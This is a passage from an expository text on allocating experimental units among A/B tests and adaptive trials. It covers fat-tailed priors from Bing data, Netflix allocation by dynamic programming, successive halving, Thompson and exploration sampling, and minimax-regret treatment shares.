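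A high cost of adopting a candidate has the same effect as a low prior mean. If adoption cost the equivalent of 5% of revenue, the firm would again run about ten trials. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) contains a similar result for an experimenter who already has several adequately sized tests and obtains enough units for one more. A new test is the better use of the extra units unless the threshold for launching a candidate is strict, when enlarging the existing tests may be better.

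### Fat tails and the evidence from Bing

A normal prior makes very large effects practically impossible. In the example, a candidate that raises revenue by 20% would be five standard deviations above the mean. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues also studied priors with *fat tails*, where the probability of an effect larger than δ shrinks only as fast as δ^(−α) when δ is large. A smaller α makes extreme effects more common.

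They explain the consequences for small trials with a rough calculation. Suppose a firm adopts only candidates whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above the average. It will then almost certainly catch any candidate whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above it. The standard error is σ/√n, so the value of the trial is roughly what the prior holds beyond 7σ/√n:

f(n) ∝ ∫ δ × δ^(−(α+1)) dδ, from 7σ/√n to infinity, ∝ n^((α−1)/2).

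If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and f is concave from the start. The first few units are then the most valuable because they are enough to reveal the rare huge success, so the firm should test every candidate. If α is above 3, f starts out convex, as with the normal prior, and a firm with few units should concentrate them on some of its candidates. The full proof adds a logarithmic correction but leaves the cutoff at 3. The result is consistent with Radner and Stiglitz, whose assumptions rule out fat tails.

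To find out which case applies in practice, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues used records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They kept 1,505 experiments on search ranking and page design, of which 1,466 passed a further check and appear in their summary table. The average experiment had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. Most changes hardly affected the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest effect was 1.525%. Bing's staff valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

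For this measure they estimated α at 1.15, far below the cutoff. They calculated that running 20% more experiments with the same total number of users would raise the expected gain by 18.49%. The rough formula gives nearly the same answer. With α = 1.15, f grows as n^0.075, so 20% more trials of 1/1.2 the size are worth 1.2 × (1/1.2)^0.075 ≈ 1.184 times as much. By the same formula, a trial with one million users has about 80% of the value of one with 20 million. Bing could have found the extra candidates by testing ideas that it had been screening out.

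A few unusual results strongly influence this kind of estimate. An engineering fault that produces several spurious large effects would look like a fat tail, and Azevedo, Deng and colleagues discarded every experiment that showed signs of such a fault. The smallest trial in the table had two million users, so the value of a trial with 100,000 users is an extrapolation.

A more serious difficulty is that the best trial size depends on the measure. The estimates of α for two measures of long-run engagement were 4 and 3.79, which favour large trials. The case for small trials at Bing is strongest for short-run measures. Bing's engineers considered the long-run measures more important, but most launch decisions relied on the short-run ones because the long-run ones are so hard to move.

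Later work supports fat tails in the short-run data. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a prior for Bing with α of about 1.31 and cited similar findings from Facebook and eBay. The published version of the Bing study, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), also concludes that simple changes in practice could make innovation more productive. The 2018 draft warns against applying its estimates to younger products or to quite different settings, such as anti-poverty programmes.

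### Computing the allocation, and Netflix's three programmes

The rule based on x* needs a curve that is first convex and then concave, and candidates with the same prior. Sudijono and colleagues solve the problem for any prior with *dynamic programming*, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. Let F(i, n) be the most that i candidates can yield with n units. If the last candidate gets j units, the others share the remaining n − j, so

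F(i, n) = the largest value of F(i − 1, n − j) + f(j), for j from 0 to n.

The program fills in a table of these values, starting with one candidate, then works backwards through it to recover the trial sizes. The number of steps grows as N² × I. With 250 million users, N² alone is more than 6 × 10¹⁶, so Sudijono and colleagues suggest assigning users in blocks. Blocks of 100,000 reduce the number of steps to 2,500² × I, or about 300 million for 50 candidates, which an ordinary computer can handle.

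The four researchers applied the method to experiments at Netflix, where three of them worked and the fourth did the research. Netflix's usual tests have several million users each. With normal priors estimated from past tests and a pool of 250 million users, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did, each much smaller. Fat tails cannot explain this result, because the priors had thin tails. A firm can benefit from running many small trials simply because its typical candidate does little harm and it has users to spare.

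The same method can divide users among programmes of experiments. It first calculates each programme's return for every possible number of users, then treats each programme as a single candidate. For three Netflix programmes, it assigned 112, 89 and 49 million users. At the best split, an extra user is worth the same in each programme; otherwise Netflix could gain by moving some users between them. Sudijono and colleagues also divided 50 additional ideas among the programmes while keeping each programme's users fixed, and the split was 30, 20 and 0. They note that the third programme might get some ideas if it had more users or a different prior.

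Netflix kept its scales and actual number of tests confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far its practice is from the optimum. Sudijono and colleagues published their code and an example dataset, with the effects multiplied by a secret random factor.

A new programme with no past tests from which to estimate a prior could aim to minimise its largest possible regret. Sudijono and colleagues show that this means dividing the units equally among all the candidates and adopting every one with a positive measured effect. The rule can do badly when most candidates are harmful. In the shop example with 100 candidates, the firm would adopt about 32 on average, for an expected total of about −77, compared with 3.49 for a firm that knows the prior. But the early trials help to estimate the prior for later ones. Sudijono and colleagues approximate the number of trials that gives the best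 estimate of the spread of effects as s²N/σ². This is about 28 in the shop example, so the firm would face little trade-off between learning the prior and earning the most from it.

### Fixed costs per trial

The plans so far count only the units each trial uses, but someone also has to build the candidate, check the data and maintain the code. This fixed cost lowers the value of every trial. The best trial size n now maximises (f(n) − cost)/n and is larger than before. The next table shows the effect on the shop example, with costs in the same unit as the gains.

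| Fixed cost per trial | Best number of trials | Shops per trial | Net value | Net value of 27 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 37 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 56 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 77 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 143 | 0.67 | −1.91 |

A cost of 0.1 is about a quarter of the value of perfect information about a candidate, but it halves the best number of trials. A firm that ignored a cost of 0.2 and ran 27 trials would lose money on the whole portfolio.

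Sudijono and colleagues repeated the Netflix calculation with a fixed cost they describe as economically significant, and with five and ten times that cost. The best plan still had at least several times as many tests as Netflix ran. But they admit that such costs are hard to measure, because each adopted change makes the product more complicated for everyone who works on it later, and a firm has to convert salaries into the unit it uses for benefits, such as viewing time, before it can subtract them.

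### A limited supply of good ideas

All the candidates above came from the same prior, however many the firm had, but an organisation that suddenly needs ten times as many ideas may find that the additional ones are worse. Most ideas already fail to improve the measure they target. Microsoft Bing's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reported that fewer than a third succeed, and that the share was lower still at Bing.

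Suppose that only ten of the shop firm's candidates have a prior mean of −5 and the rest have a prior mean of −10. Perfect information about one of the weaker candidates is worth 0.042, a tenth of the earlier figure. Each shop in a trial of a weaker candidate contributes at most 0.00014, while the last shop in a 100-shop trial of a better candidate contributes 0.0011. The firm should therefore run a 100-shop trial of each of the ten better candidates and ignore the rest, however many there are. Its total falls from 3.49 to 2.58.

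This argument holds only if someone can tell the better candidates from the weaker ones before testing. Bing's experimenters considered themselves poor at this, and the Bing study relied on that judgment when it treated the ideas as equally promising. If people can't rank ideas, screening them before a trial throws away good ones along with the bad. But the Bing data include only ideas that someone had thought worth building, so we can't tell from them how good the next thousand would have been. Sudijono and colleagues also leave this question open.

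The people who propose candidates may also have different goals from the firm. In the first table, the chance that a trial leads to adoption rises from 8% with 37 shops to 15% with 1,000. A team that wants its own idea adopted will therefore ask for a large trial, even when the firm would do better with many small ones. Sudijono and colleagues assume that someone assigns the units for the whole programme. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) notes that most work on experimental design leaves out this conflict of interest, and proposes to address it through how a firm pays its teams.

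### When effects do not add up

The combined effect of two successful changes can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects, for instance if both solve the same problem for the same customers. Other changes may work only in combination. Technology companies once debated whether to test changes in all possible combinations. According to Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, the companies settled on running tests in parallel and analysing each one separately, which is consistent with treating the effects as additive.

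This matters more when the firm adopts more candidates. The best plan for the shops leads to about two adoptions on average from 27 trials, so there is usually only one pair to consider. A programme with thousands of small tests may adopt hundreds of changes, each with a small estimated gain, without having measured most of the combinations. The firm could check the total gain by keeping a group of users on the old version and comparing them with everyone else.

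A firm can also put the same user into several tests at once. If each unit can take part in k trials, the firm in effect has kN units, although no single trial can use more than N. With k = 3 and enough candidates, the shop firm could run 80 trials worth about 10.5 in total, instead of 27 worth 3.49. The extra trials are useful only if the treatments don't affect each other's results.

Sometimes the firm can adopt only one candidate, as with competing designs for the same page, so the total value is no longer the sum of the trials' values. For the shops, the best number of trials falls to about 20 and the total value to 2.2. Running 27 trials would reduce the total value only slightly, because the firm would seldom have had many candidates to adopt anyway. For Netflix, Sudijono and colleagues found a much larger drop in the best number of tests when only one candidate could win. The firm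 misses good ideas if it runs too few tests, and often picks a candidate that had a lucky result if it runs too many.

### Allocating units to avoid missed discoveries

Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*, start from a different aim. They take the list of trials as fixed and try to limit the chance of missing a worthwhile candidate, known as a Type 2 error. For each trial, the firm names the smallest improvement Δᵢ it would care about, beyond whatever threshold the candidate has to meet. The trial misses an improvement of that size with probability

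Φ(q − Δᵢ√nᵢ/σᵢ),

where q is the cutoff for statistical significance, 1.645 at the one-sided 5% level. To make the worst of these probabilities as small as possible, the firm has to make them all equal. It does this by assigning units in proportion to (σᵢ/Δᵢ)². If two trials are equally noisy but the firm wants to detect a gain of 1% in one and 2% in the other, the first gets four times as many units.

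An older rule divides units in proportion to σᵢ² alone, to estimate every effect with the same precision. Yang and colleagues compared it with the new rule in 1,000 simulated portfolios of 50 trials. They drew the noise at random from 0.5 to 2 and the smallest worthwhile effect from 0.01 to 1. With 80,000 units, the worst trial failed to detect its effect nearly 75% of the time under the older rule and about 10% under the new one. The two rules hardly differed when units were very scarce or very plentiful.

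Part of this advantage comes from the wide range of effects in the simulation. A trial with a smallest effect of 0.01 needs 2,500 times as many units as an equally noisy one with a smallest effect of 0.5. Judging the portfolio by its worst trial therefore puts most of the budget into the hardest trials. A firm that wanted the greatest total gain might drop those trials.

The two aims can lead to very different portfolios. In the most valuable plan for the shops, a trial with the usual 5% significance level would miss a true gain of 2.5% about 87% of the time. The plan still works best because the firm adopts on weaker evidence than that and tests enough candidates to make up for many misses. Yang and colleagues' rule suits a firm that is committed to every trial on its list and for which a miss is especially harmful. The rule doesn't identify when the list is too long, and with 100 identical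 candidates it would give each ten shops.

The rule also needs the noise level of each trial, which firms usually estimate from a small pilot. Such estimates are too low more than half the time, and a trial sized on a low estimate gets too few units. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the pilot estimates by correction factors before dividing the budget. In their simulations, a version that uses only the pilot data did nearly as well as is possible with the true noise levels.

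### When generated candidates outnumber the available units

Large companies run many experiments. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 16,871 launched by Google's search team in 2023. They explain that experimental units are still scarce because overlapping tests can interfere with each other, decisions have deadlines, and companies hesitate to expose many people to changes that may be worse.

With generative AI, the number of candidates can grow much faster than the number of users. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) describes companies that may get hundreds of new treatments at once from such systems, too many for an ordinary A/B test to compare reliably. It proposes an exploratory phase to narrow down the candidates, then a separate phase to validate the winner.

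According to the production function, once the firm has N/x* candidates, more of the same kind add nothing because it has no units left to test them with. For the shops, this happens at the 27th candidate. Using a language model to write a thousand more would not raise the total above 3.5, so the money spent on it would be wasted.

Better or more varied candidates would still help. If the prior standard deviation rose from 5 to 6 while the mean stayed at −5, the same 27 trials would be worth about 9.0 instead of 3.5, because more candidates would have large positive effects and candidates would be easier to tell apart. Near-copies of one idea don't provide this variety because they tend to succeed or fail together.

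## Moving the budget as results arrive

The plans in the last section fixed the size of every trial before any results arrived. A system that receives results during testing can move units from candidates that look poor to the others. It can do this once, in a few rounds, or after every unit.

### One test, then a commitment

The simplest scheme moves the budget only once. The system tries two candidates on small groups, then gives the one that did better to everybody else, as marketers do with email subject lines. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2019) shows how to calculate how large the two groups should be.

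Their model counts the payoffs of the people in the test, which the A/B testing problem ignored. There are N people in all, and n of them try each candidate. The average payoffs of the two candidates come from the same normal prior, with standard deviation σ, and individual responses vary around these averages with standard deviation s. After the test, the system commits to whichever candidate did better, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The expected total payoff is highest when

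n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)².

For a large population this is close to (s/2σ)√N. The square root comes from balancing two losses. Half the people in the test get the worse candidate, so the loss during the test grows in proportion to n. After the test, the chance of having picked the wrong candidate shrinks as 1/√n. The typical gap between the candidates when the system makes this mistake also shrinks as 1/√n, so the expected loss per remaining person shrinks as 1/n. The total loss is roughly

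(σ/√π) × [2n + Ns²/(2nσ²)],

which is smallest when the two terms in the brackets are equal, at n = (s/2σ)√N.

Feit and Berman estimated a prior from 2,101 past website tests, in which click rates averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. They compared several plans for choosing between two pages for 100,000 visitors. The conventional plan sets the sample size with a power calculation for detecting a 2% relative improvement.

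| Plan | Test visitors per page | Chance of committing to the worse page | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Conventional test | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |
| Profit-maximising test | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |
| Perfect information | 0 | 0% | 69,693 |

The smaller test picks the worse page nearly three times as often but earns more, because its mistakes mostly involve pages that are almost equally good. Quadrupling the population to 400,000 visitors doubles the test size given by the formula, to about 4,730 per page.

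The difference is larger when responses are noisy. For an advertising campaign with an audience of one million, a conventional test would have needed 4.8 million people in each group. The profit-maximising test needed 11,391 and led to the wrong choice 6.9% of the time.

The test groups need not be the same size. Feit and Berman also studied a retailer whose past tests suggested that about three quarters of its catalogue mailings were profitable. In the best test for a list of 100,000 customers, the retailer would send the catalogue to 1,884 and withhold it from 588. In the website example, they found that making a test too small loses more than making it too large by the same amount, so a firm that is unsure of its prior should probably choose a larger test.

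### Halving the field

With more than two candidates, a single test uses many units on candidates that the first results would have ruled out. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced a method, now usually called successive halving, that drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. It divides the budget equally among the rounds, and each round's units equally among the remaining candidates.

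Suppose it has eight candidates and 2,400 units. Reducing eight to one takes three rounds, so each round gets 800 units.

| Round | Candidates left | New units for each | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

The two finalists receive 700 units each, compared with 300 under an equal split. The extra units come from the four candidates dropped after 100 units each. If the true success rates are 50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 15%, an equal split picks the wrong candidate about 11% of the time and successive halving about 3%.

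The method works less well if the other candidates are all nearly as good as the best one. If the best succeeds 50% of the time and the other seven 45%, the first round drops the best candidate about 18% of the time, and it cannot return in later rounds.

*Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) gives a guarantee for the final choice. With n candidates and T units in total, the chance of ending up with a candidate more than ε worse than the best is at most

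3 log₂n × exp(−ε²T / (32 n log₂n)).

The error therefore falls exponentially with the budget, but the bound is very loose. With eight candidates, 2,400 units and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 8.9, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 1.6 million units.

The system has to know its budget in advance to divide it into rounds. If it doesn't know the budget, it can run the method with a small one and keep doubling it until the result is good enough. According to *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), which applied successive halving to the settings of machine-learning programs, this uses at most twice the budget that would have been sufficient.

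### Thompson sampling and exploration sampling

Successive halving gives a candidate that barely survives a round the same budget as a clear leader. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, adjusts the budget gradually by giving each candidate a share of the next units equal to the current probability that it is the best.

The system can avoid calculating that probability directly by drawing one possible success rate from each candidate's posterior and assigning the next unit to the candidate with the highest draw. For yes-or-no outcomes and a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, a candidate with r successes in m attempts has a Beta(1 + r, 1 + m − r) posterior.

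Thompson sampling, like other strategies that protect the people in a trial, is slow to reveal whether the runner-up is really worse. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, proposed a modification for organisations that care mainly about the final choice. Their rule, *exploration sampling*, gives each candidate a share proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the candidate is best. The table shows how each rule would divide a batch of 200 patients among four reminder schedules, early in a trial and later.

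| Schedule | Early p | Thompson | Exploration | Later p | Thompson | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 140 | 91 | 0.95 | 190 | 99 |
| B | 0.20 | 40 | 69 | 0.04 | 8 | 80 |
| C | 0.08 | 16 | 32 | 0.008 | 2 | 17 |
| D | 0.02 | 4 | 8 | 0.002 | 0 | 4 |

Once schedule A is probably the best, Thompson sampling nearly stops testing the others. Exploration sampling never gives A more than half the batch, and it gives most of the rest to A's closest rival. Kasy and Sautmann show that Thompson sampling would produce the same shares if it could never assign the same candidate twice in a row. With only two candidates, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so each gets half the batch.

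Kasy and Sautmann claimed that the expected loss from the final choice falls at the fastest exponential rate possible for any rule that gives half its units to the best candidate. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, and Kasy and Sautmann withdrew the claim in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"* (2021). The original proof relied on the share of units given to each candidate converging over many waves. The shares can converge in this sense even if, after T waves, there is a one-in-T chance that the worst candidate has received all the units, but the chance of a wrong choice then cannot shrink exponentially.

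A weaker result still holds. Under exploration sampling, the posterior probability that the best candidate is best approaches 1 as fast as it can under any rule that gives that candidate half the units. The counterexample is also far from practical settings, since the existing proof requires more than 10³⁴⁷ candidates, though Kasy and Sautmann presume smaller examples exist. The practical case for exploration sampling therefore depends on simulations and field experience.

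### The rules on real data

Kasy and Sautmann used exploration sampling in an experiment with Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit that gives farmers advice by phone. The organisation wanted to know how best to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state with an automated call. It tested six combinations of call time and text-message alert on 10,000 phone numbers, in 17 waves of up to 600. A call succeeded if the farmer answered five questions. In June 2019, a wave began every other day and finished the next day, so its results could determine the share of numbers assigned to each combination in the following wave.

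| Call time | Text message | Numbers called | Success rate | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 1 hour before | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours before | 1,485 | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| 10 am | 24 hours before | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour before | 1,081 | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 am | None | 903 | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| 6:30 pm | None | 366 | 14.5% | 1.1% |

Overall, 18.04% of the calls succeeded. From the estimated success rates, Kasy and Sautmann calculated that an equal split would have achieved 17.15%, so the adaptive design produced about 89 more completed calls than an equal split would have. They did not run a parallel experiment with an equal split to confirm this. There is still a one-in-four chance that another method is better than the leader, although probably not by much.

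Kasy and Sautmann compared the designs by simulating three published experiments in development economics 100,000 times each, using the original success rates and sample sizes. The table gives their results for ten waves, with losses in percentage points relative to the best candidate.

| Pattern of success rates | Design | Picks the best | Loss from final choice | Loss during trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
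| Evenly spaced | Equal split | 93.3% | 0.51 | 17.8 |
| | Thompson | 98.2% | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| | Exploration | 98.9% | 0.08 | 7.0 |
| Two close leaders | Equal split | 74.9% | 0.54 | 12.0 |
| | Thompson | 80.1% | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| | Exploration | 82.0% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Several close leaders | Equal split | 52.4% | 0.85 | 7.4 |
| | Thompson | 58.9% | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| | Exploration | 59.2% | 0.60 | 3.1 |

Both adaptive rules did better than the equal split on every measure. The choice between them depends on how many people the final decision will affect. With evenly spaced rates, exploration sampling loses 2.85 points more per person than the other adaptive rule during the trial but 0.05 points less per person afterwards, so it is the better rule only if the later population is more than about 57 times as large as the trial. With two close leaders, that threshold falls to about 12 times.

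These simulations use real success rates but idealised conditions. Each outcome arrives before the next wave starts, and the success rates never change.

### The value of the next observation

Thompson sampling and exploration sampling both use the probability that a candidate is the best. The *knowledge gradient* instead assigns the next unit or batch to the candidate whose result is expected to improve the final decision most per pound spent. It applies the value of information from the first section one step at a time, as if the system had to make its final decision immediately after the next result.

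Suppose the clinics can adopt only one of three schedules. The table gives the current estimate of each schedule's effect, in extra kept appointments per 100, and the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty. The clinics would use the next batch of patients to measure one of these effects with a standard error of 2.

| Schedule | Estimated effect | Uncertainty | Value of the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
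| A | 5 | 1 | 0.002 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |

The system should test B. The estimate of A's effect is already fairly precise, so one more batch is unlikely to push A below B. C's effect is as uncertain as B's, but C is so far behind that even a very good result would rarely put it in front.

The rule can go wrong if it looks only one observation ahead, because a single unit may have almost no chance of changing the decision even when a few dozen would be valuable, as the shop example showed. *Explore Then Confirm* (Li, Chick and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that considers batches of many sizes and uses the highest value per unit for each candidate. This is the sequential counterpart of the best trial size x* in the last section.

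### When one trial informs several candidates

The effects of the three schedules were independent, but candidates' effects often share a cause. Suppose two schedules send more text messages. Each has an expected effect of −2 with a standard deviation of 3, and their effects have a correlation of 0.8. If the clinics test the first schedule and measure an effect 4 points better than expected, they should raise their estimate for that schedule by 2.8 points and their estimate for the untested one by 2.2. The standard deviation for the untested schedule falls from 3 to 2.2, although no patient has received it.

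If the clinics can adopt both schedules, a trial of the first is worth 0.30 for the decision about that schedule and another 0.17 for the decision about the second. A system that ignored the correlation would miss the 0.17 and undervalue the trial by more than a third.

If the clinics have to choose one of the two schedules, the correlation instead makes the trial less valuable. A good result for the first schedule then raises both estimates and gives little evidence about which is better. With equal prior means, the trial is worth 1.0 if the effects are independent and 0.2 if their correlation is 0.8.

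Effects can also be negatively correlated, as when two treatments are based on competing explanations of the same disease. In *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, Francetich (2014) studied a decision-maker with two projects, exactly one of which can succeed. That project yields successes worth 1 each at random times, at an average rate λ. Each project costs c per unit of time to run, and the decision-maker discounts future payoffs at a rate ρ. She can run either project, both or neither.

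A long period without success makes her less confident in the project she is running and more confident in the other one. In this model she never switches, because failure first brings her to a point where both projects seem about equally likely to be the right one. Her next step depends on costs and patience. If ρ(2c − λ) ≤ λ(λ − c), she adds the second project and keeps the first. Otherwise she gives up on both.

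Take λ = 0.7 a year, c = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1. The best plan is to run both projects whenever the probability that the first is the right one lies between

[(λ + ρ)/(λ + ρ + c)] × c/λ ≈ 0.31

and 0.69. A decision-maker who starts out 90% confident in the first project runs it alone for two years and then, if it has produced nothing, adds the second. If c were 0.5 and ρ were 1, she would abandon research after about 2.6 years without ever having tried the other project.

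Running both projects at once is attractive partly because the decision-maker learns from the first success which one works. Joint testing would lose this advantage if she could see that something had succeeded but not which project was responsible. Francetich shows that she would then run a single project for longer, and would never run both together if costs were too high relative to the success rate.

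### Reallocating patients across a portfolio of drug trials

Li and colleagues simulated a fund that develops 15 drugs for rare childhood cancers, with a budget of £350.4 million. Each drug first goes through an exploratory phase, which costs £230,000 per patient. The fund then pays for confirmatory trials of the most promising drugs, at £43.8 million each, and earns revenue from those that pass. The usual plan would test every drug on 30 patients in the exploratory phase, which would use £103.5 million and leave enough for five confirmatory trials.

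They compared this plan with the knowledge gradient, which assigned patients one at a time and stopped when another patient would cost more than the information was worth. With 15 drugs or fewer, the knowledge gradient did worse than the equal split. It spent far too much on drugs that would go to confirmatory trials anyway, which left less money for those trials.

A cap of 30 exploratory patients per drug corrected this. The capped rule produced 7.6% more total value than the equal split, or about the same value with £43.8 million less starting capital. But it produced 8.3% fewer successful drugs, because it was designed to increase financial value, which included unspent money. With smaller budgets of up to six times the cost of a confirmatory trial, the capped rule did better on both measures.

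The simulation assumes the fund learns each patient's outcome before it assigns the next patient. It also treats the drugs as unrelated and leaves out the difficulty of moving staff and patients between trials. Li and colleagues call the work preliminary.

### The case for fixing the design in advance

An adaptive rule can respond only to outcomes that have arrived, and cancer outcomes usually take months. Suppose the clinics enrol 100 patients a day and learn 30 days later whether each one attended. The system would assign 3,000 patients before the first outcome arrived, so in a trial of 3,000 patients an adaptive rule would never change an assignment.

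Changes over time, or drift, are a more serious problem because they can make equally good options look different. Suppose 80% of patients attend under either of two schedules in an ordinary month, and 60% do in a flu month. The system gives each schedule to 500 patients in the first month, which is ordinary. Early results favour A by chance, so in the second month, when flu arrives, the system gives A to 900 patients and B to 100. A's overall attendance is 67%, and B's is 77%. The ten-point gap is entirely due to most of A's patients coming in the flu month, while most of B's came in the ordinary one. An equal split in both months would have shown no difference.

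Adaptive sampling also distorts simple averages, even if nothing drifts. For example, a system might try a candidate with a 50% success rate on one patient, try it on a second only if the first succeeds, and then stop. The observed success rate would be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because after an initial failure the system collects no more data that could raise the estimate.

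This distortion matters less for choosing a candidate than for reporting its effect. In Kasy and Sautmann's model, the system needs only the number of attempts and successes to calculate the posterior, regardless of why it assigned each unit. The posterior remains valid if the prior is accurate and nothing drifts, but the raw success rate is still a misleading forecast.

Fixed designs are also easier to run and check. An auditor of a fixed test needs to know the group sizes, the decision rule and the end date, whereas an auditor of an adaptive trial needs a record of how the system chose each assignment and what data it had at the time. Feit and Berman make this argument for a single test followed by a commitment to one option, and their figures suggest that this simpler design can perform almost as well. In the website example, Thompson sampling earned 69,672 clicks, only 136 more than the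 best fixed test. But its advantage grew with the number of candidates, and it avoided the occasional large loss when a fixed test picks the wrong one.

### Batches and minimum shares

A system that changes the shares only a few times keeps much of the benefit of adapting. In Kasy and Sautmann's simulations, exploration sampling with two waves improved the final choice by 64% to 79% as much as it did with ten. With two waves, the system can also wait for late results before revising the shares, and an auditor has only one revision to check. If the outcome takes longer than the organisation can wait, a fixed design is the only option.

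Batches also help with drift if the system compares candidates within each batch instead of pooling all the data. In the flu example, A and B have the same attendance in each month, so the false difference disappears. This works only if the system still assigns some patients to every candidate in every batch.

A minimum share guarantees this. *A Comparison of Methods for Adaptive Experimentation* (2022) includes one such rule, *tempered Thompson sampling*, which divides part of each batch equally and the rest by Thompson's probabilities. If the system divided a fifth of the later batch of 200 patients equally, schedule A would get 162 patients instead of 190, and schedule D would get 10 instead of none. However, more people would receive candidates that look inferior.

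Minimum shares also make it possible to correct the distorted averages. The basic correction weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the system would assign that candidate, so an outcome with a 5% assignment probability counts twenty times. This correction can't work in the two-patient example because the probability of a second trial after a failure was zero, so there are no outcomes from such trials to weight.

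Large weights make the estimate noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that starts from a score combining the weights with a model's predictions of the outcomes. Their method requires assignment probabilities above zero and continued sampling of every candidate, among other conditions. Because the probabilities must also be known, the method doesn't cover data from a system whose assignment rule is a black box. An organisation that plans to publish estimates from an adaptive trial should have the system record each probability when it makes the assignment.

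## Spreading treatments when probabilities are unknown

Most of the methods so far start from a prior, which firms such as Microsoft and Netflix can estimate from their past tests. Without comparable tests, a system may have only bounds on how good or bad a candidate could be. The economist Charles Manski has argued since 2007 that it can then be reasonable to give some people the candidate and others the baseline, even if nobody learns anything from the split.

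### Bounds without a prior

Suppose the clinics send a letter to every patient who misses an appointment, and they know from long experience that half of these patients rebook. They are considering sending a text message instead. Another network tried text messages on a large group of patients, but it has outcomes for only half of them. Of those, 60% rebooked. The true rate for the whole group was therefore between 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, if none of the other patients rebooked, and 30% + 50% = 80%, if all of them did.

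Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this situation *partial identification*, meaning that the data and some credible assumptions confine a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, so a pilot ten times as large with the same share missing would still leave a range of 50 percentage points.

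If the clinics assumed that the untraced patients behaved like the others, they would get a single rate of 60% and should text everyone. But patients who drop out of the records may well differ from those who stay in touch. Manski warns more generally that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

A prior over the range has the same weakness. If every rate from 30% to 80% is equally likely, the average is 55% and texting looks better than the letter. If the prior gives more weight to lower rates, the average might be 45%, and the letter looks better. The clinics can't determine from the old pilot which prior to use.

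### Minimax regret

Two well-known rules need only the bounds. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. The letter guarantees 50% and the text message only 30%, so maximin keeps the letter. Wald thought this kind of rule reasonable for someone without a prior, but the statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that it was "ultra-pessimistic" and could make a decision-maker ignore any amount of evidence. In an example from Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, a planner knows the baseline's success rate, and the candidate might be worse. Maximin then keeps the baseline whatever a trial of the candidate finds, because any plan that sometimes adopts the candidate has some chance of adopting a bad one, and maximin ranks plans only by their worst case.

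Savage's alternative was *minimax regret*. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret across all possible states of the world, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the clinics keep the letter and texting would have achieved 80%, their regret is 0.30 rebookings per patient. If they text everyone and the rate turns out to be 30%, their regret is 0.20. A system that must treat everyone alike should therefore text everyone.

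### The share that balances the two mistakes

The clinics can do better by dividing their patients between the two treatments. Suppose the baseline has an average outcome of a, and the candidate has an unknown average outcome b between L and U, where L < a < U. If a share d of the patients gets the candidate and the rest get the baseline, the average outcome is (1 − d)a + db.

If the candidate is better than the baseline, the mistake is to have withheld it from the share 1 − d. The regret is (1 − d)(b − a), which is at most (1 − d)(U − a). If the candidate is worse, the mistake is to have given it to the share d, and the regret is at most d(a − L). The first of these limits falls as d rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

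(1 − d)(U − a) = d(a − L), which gives d = (U − a)/(U − L).

The largest possible regret is then (U − a)(a − L)/(U − L). For the clinics, a = 0.5, L = 0.3 and U = 0.8, so the share is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

| Share of patients texted | Regret if texting achieves 80% | Regret if texting achieves 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
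| 80% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

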